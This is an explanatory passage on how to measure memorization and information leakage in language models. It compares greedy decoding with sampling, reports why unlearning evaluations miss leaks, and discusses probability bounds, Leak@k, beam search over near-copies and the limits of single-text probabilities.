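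A model can reproduce a short passage without having memorized it. With greedy decoding, OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of 10-token continuations from Wikipedia articles in its training data and 1.84% of those from newer articles. For 50-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The probability is a valid prediction of the output in every case, but only the comparison with newer articles shows whether memorization explains the output.

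### Unlearning that fails under sampling

Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that all the leading unlearning methods they tested leaked information in some sampled answers, although greedy decoding suggested that the unlearning had worked. They sampled many answers to each question about the supposedly forgotten material and graded each answer from 0 to 1 by how much it revealed, for example by measuring its overlap with the original answer.

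The researchers also calculate an upper bound on a model's average leakage for a question. It is roughly the average leakage in the samples plus a margin for sampling error:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of samples and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance that the bounds are wrong. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is about 14% for 100 samples and about 4% for 1,000, even if no answer reveals anything. The bound can certify that leakage is low, but a high value can also mean that the evaluator took too few samples.

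Scholten and colleagues propose training that lowers the entropy of a model's answers about information it should forget, while keeping its other answers varied. Sampled answers then become more like the greedy answer, which reduces leaks if the greedy answer is safe. Fewer leaks do not by themselves show that the information is gone from the model.

*Leak@k* (2025) criticizes earlier work for averaging leakage over individual answers instead of measuring how it grows with repeated tries. If 2% of answers reveal a secret, the average is low, but someone who asks 100 times has an 87% chance of getting it. The paper also shows that sampling one unlikely token can make the rest of a sensitive answer likely. In its example, once a model sampled the first sensitive token, "1", later tokens in the answer, such as "3" and "years", became much more likely. Greedy decoding never reaches that continuation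 if a different first token ranks higher.

### One exact text or a large class

How informative one score is depends largely on how many texts count as the behavior. An exact copy is one text, so its probability after a given prompt is the probability of the behavior. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 50-token passage has more than $10^{12}$ near-copies that differ from it in at most two tokens. But if the passage is strongly memorized, a small number of these texts can account for most of the probability.

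Beam search has a good chance of finding any text with a probability of at least 0.001, because such a text departs from the model's top choice at no more than nine positions. A token that isn't the top choice has a probability of at most one half, so ten of them would limit the text's probability to $0.5^{10}$, which is just below 0.001. For another *Gatsby* passage, beam search found 89% of the near-copy probability estimated from 10,000 samples, using about as much computation as 20 samples.

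A long sentence can have many good translations, and the probability is split among them. Each one can be very unlikely even when their total probability is close to one, so an empty output can be more likely than any of them. LLaMA's results on factual questions fit this explanation, because its most likely output was more often a real answer when the question had only one correct answer.

Lum and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the male or female words that could come next. Those totals were accurate for that position, but they didn't predict bias in the stories because the prompt and the task had changed. The number of texts therefore doesn't explain all the results on social bias. Even the total probability of a class of outputs applies only to the prompt and decoding settings used to calculate it.

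Hayes and colleagues suggest using their method to measure the risk of other unwanted outputs, including harmful content. The method would suit a particular password or home address, where an exact match matters. A model could word harmful instructions in thousands of ways, so the probability of one wording would be only a lower bound on the risk.
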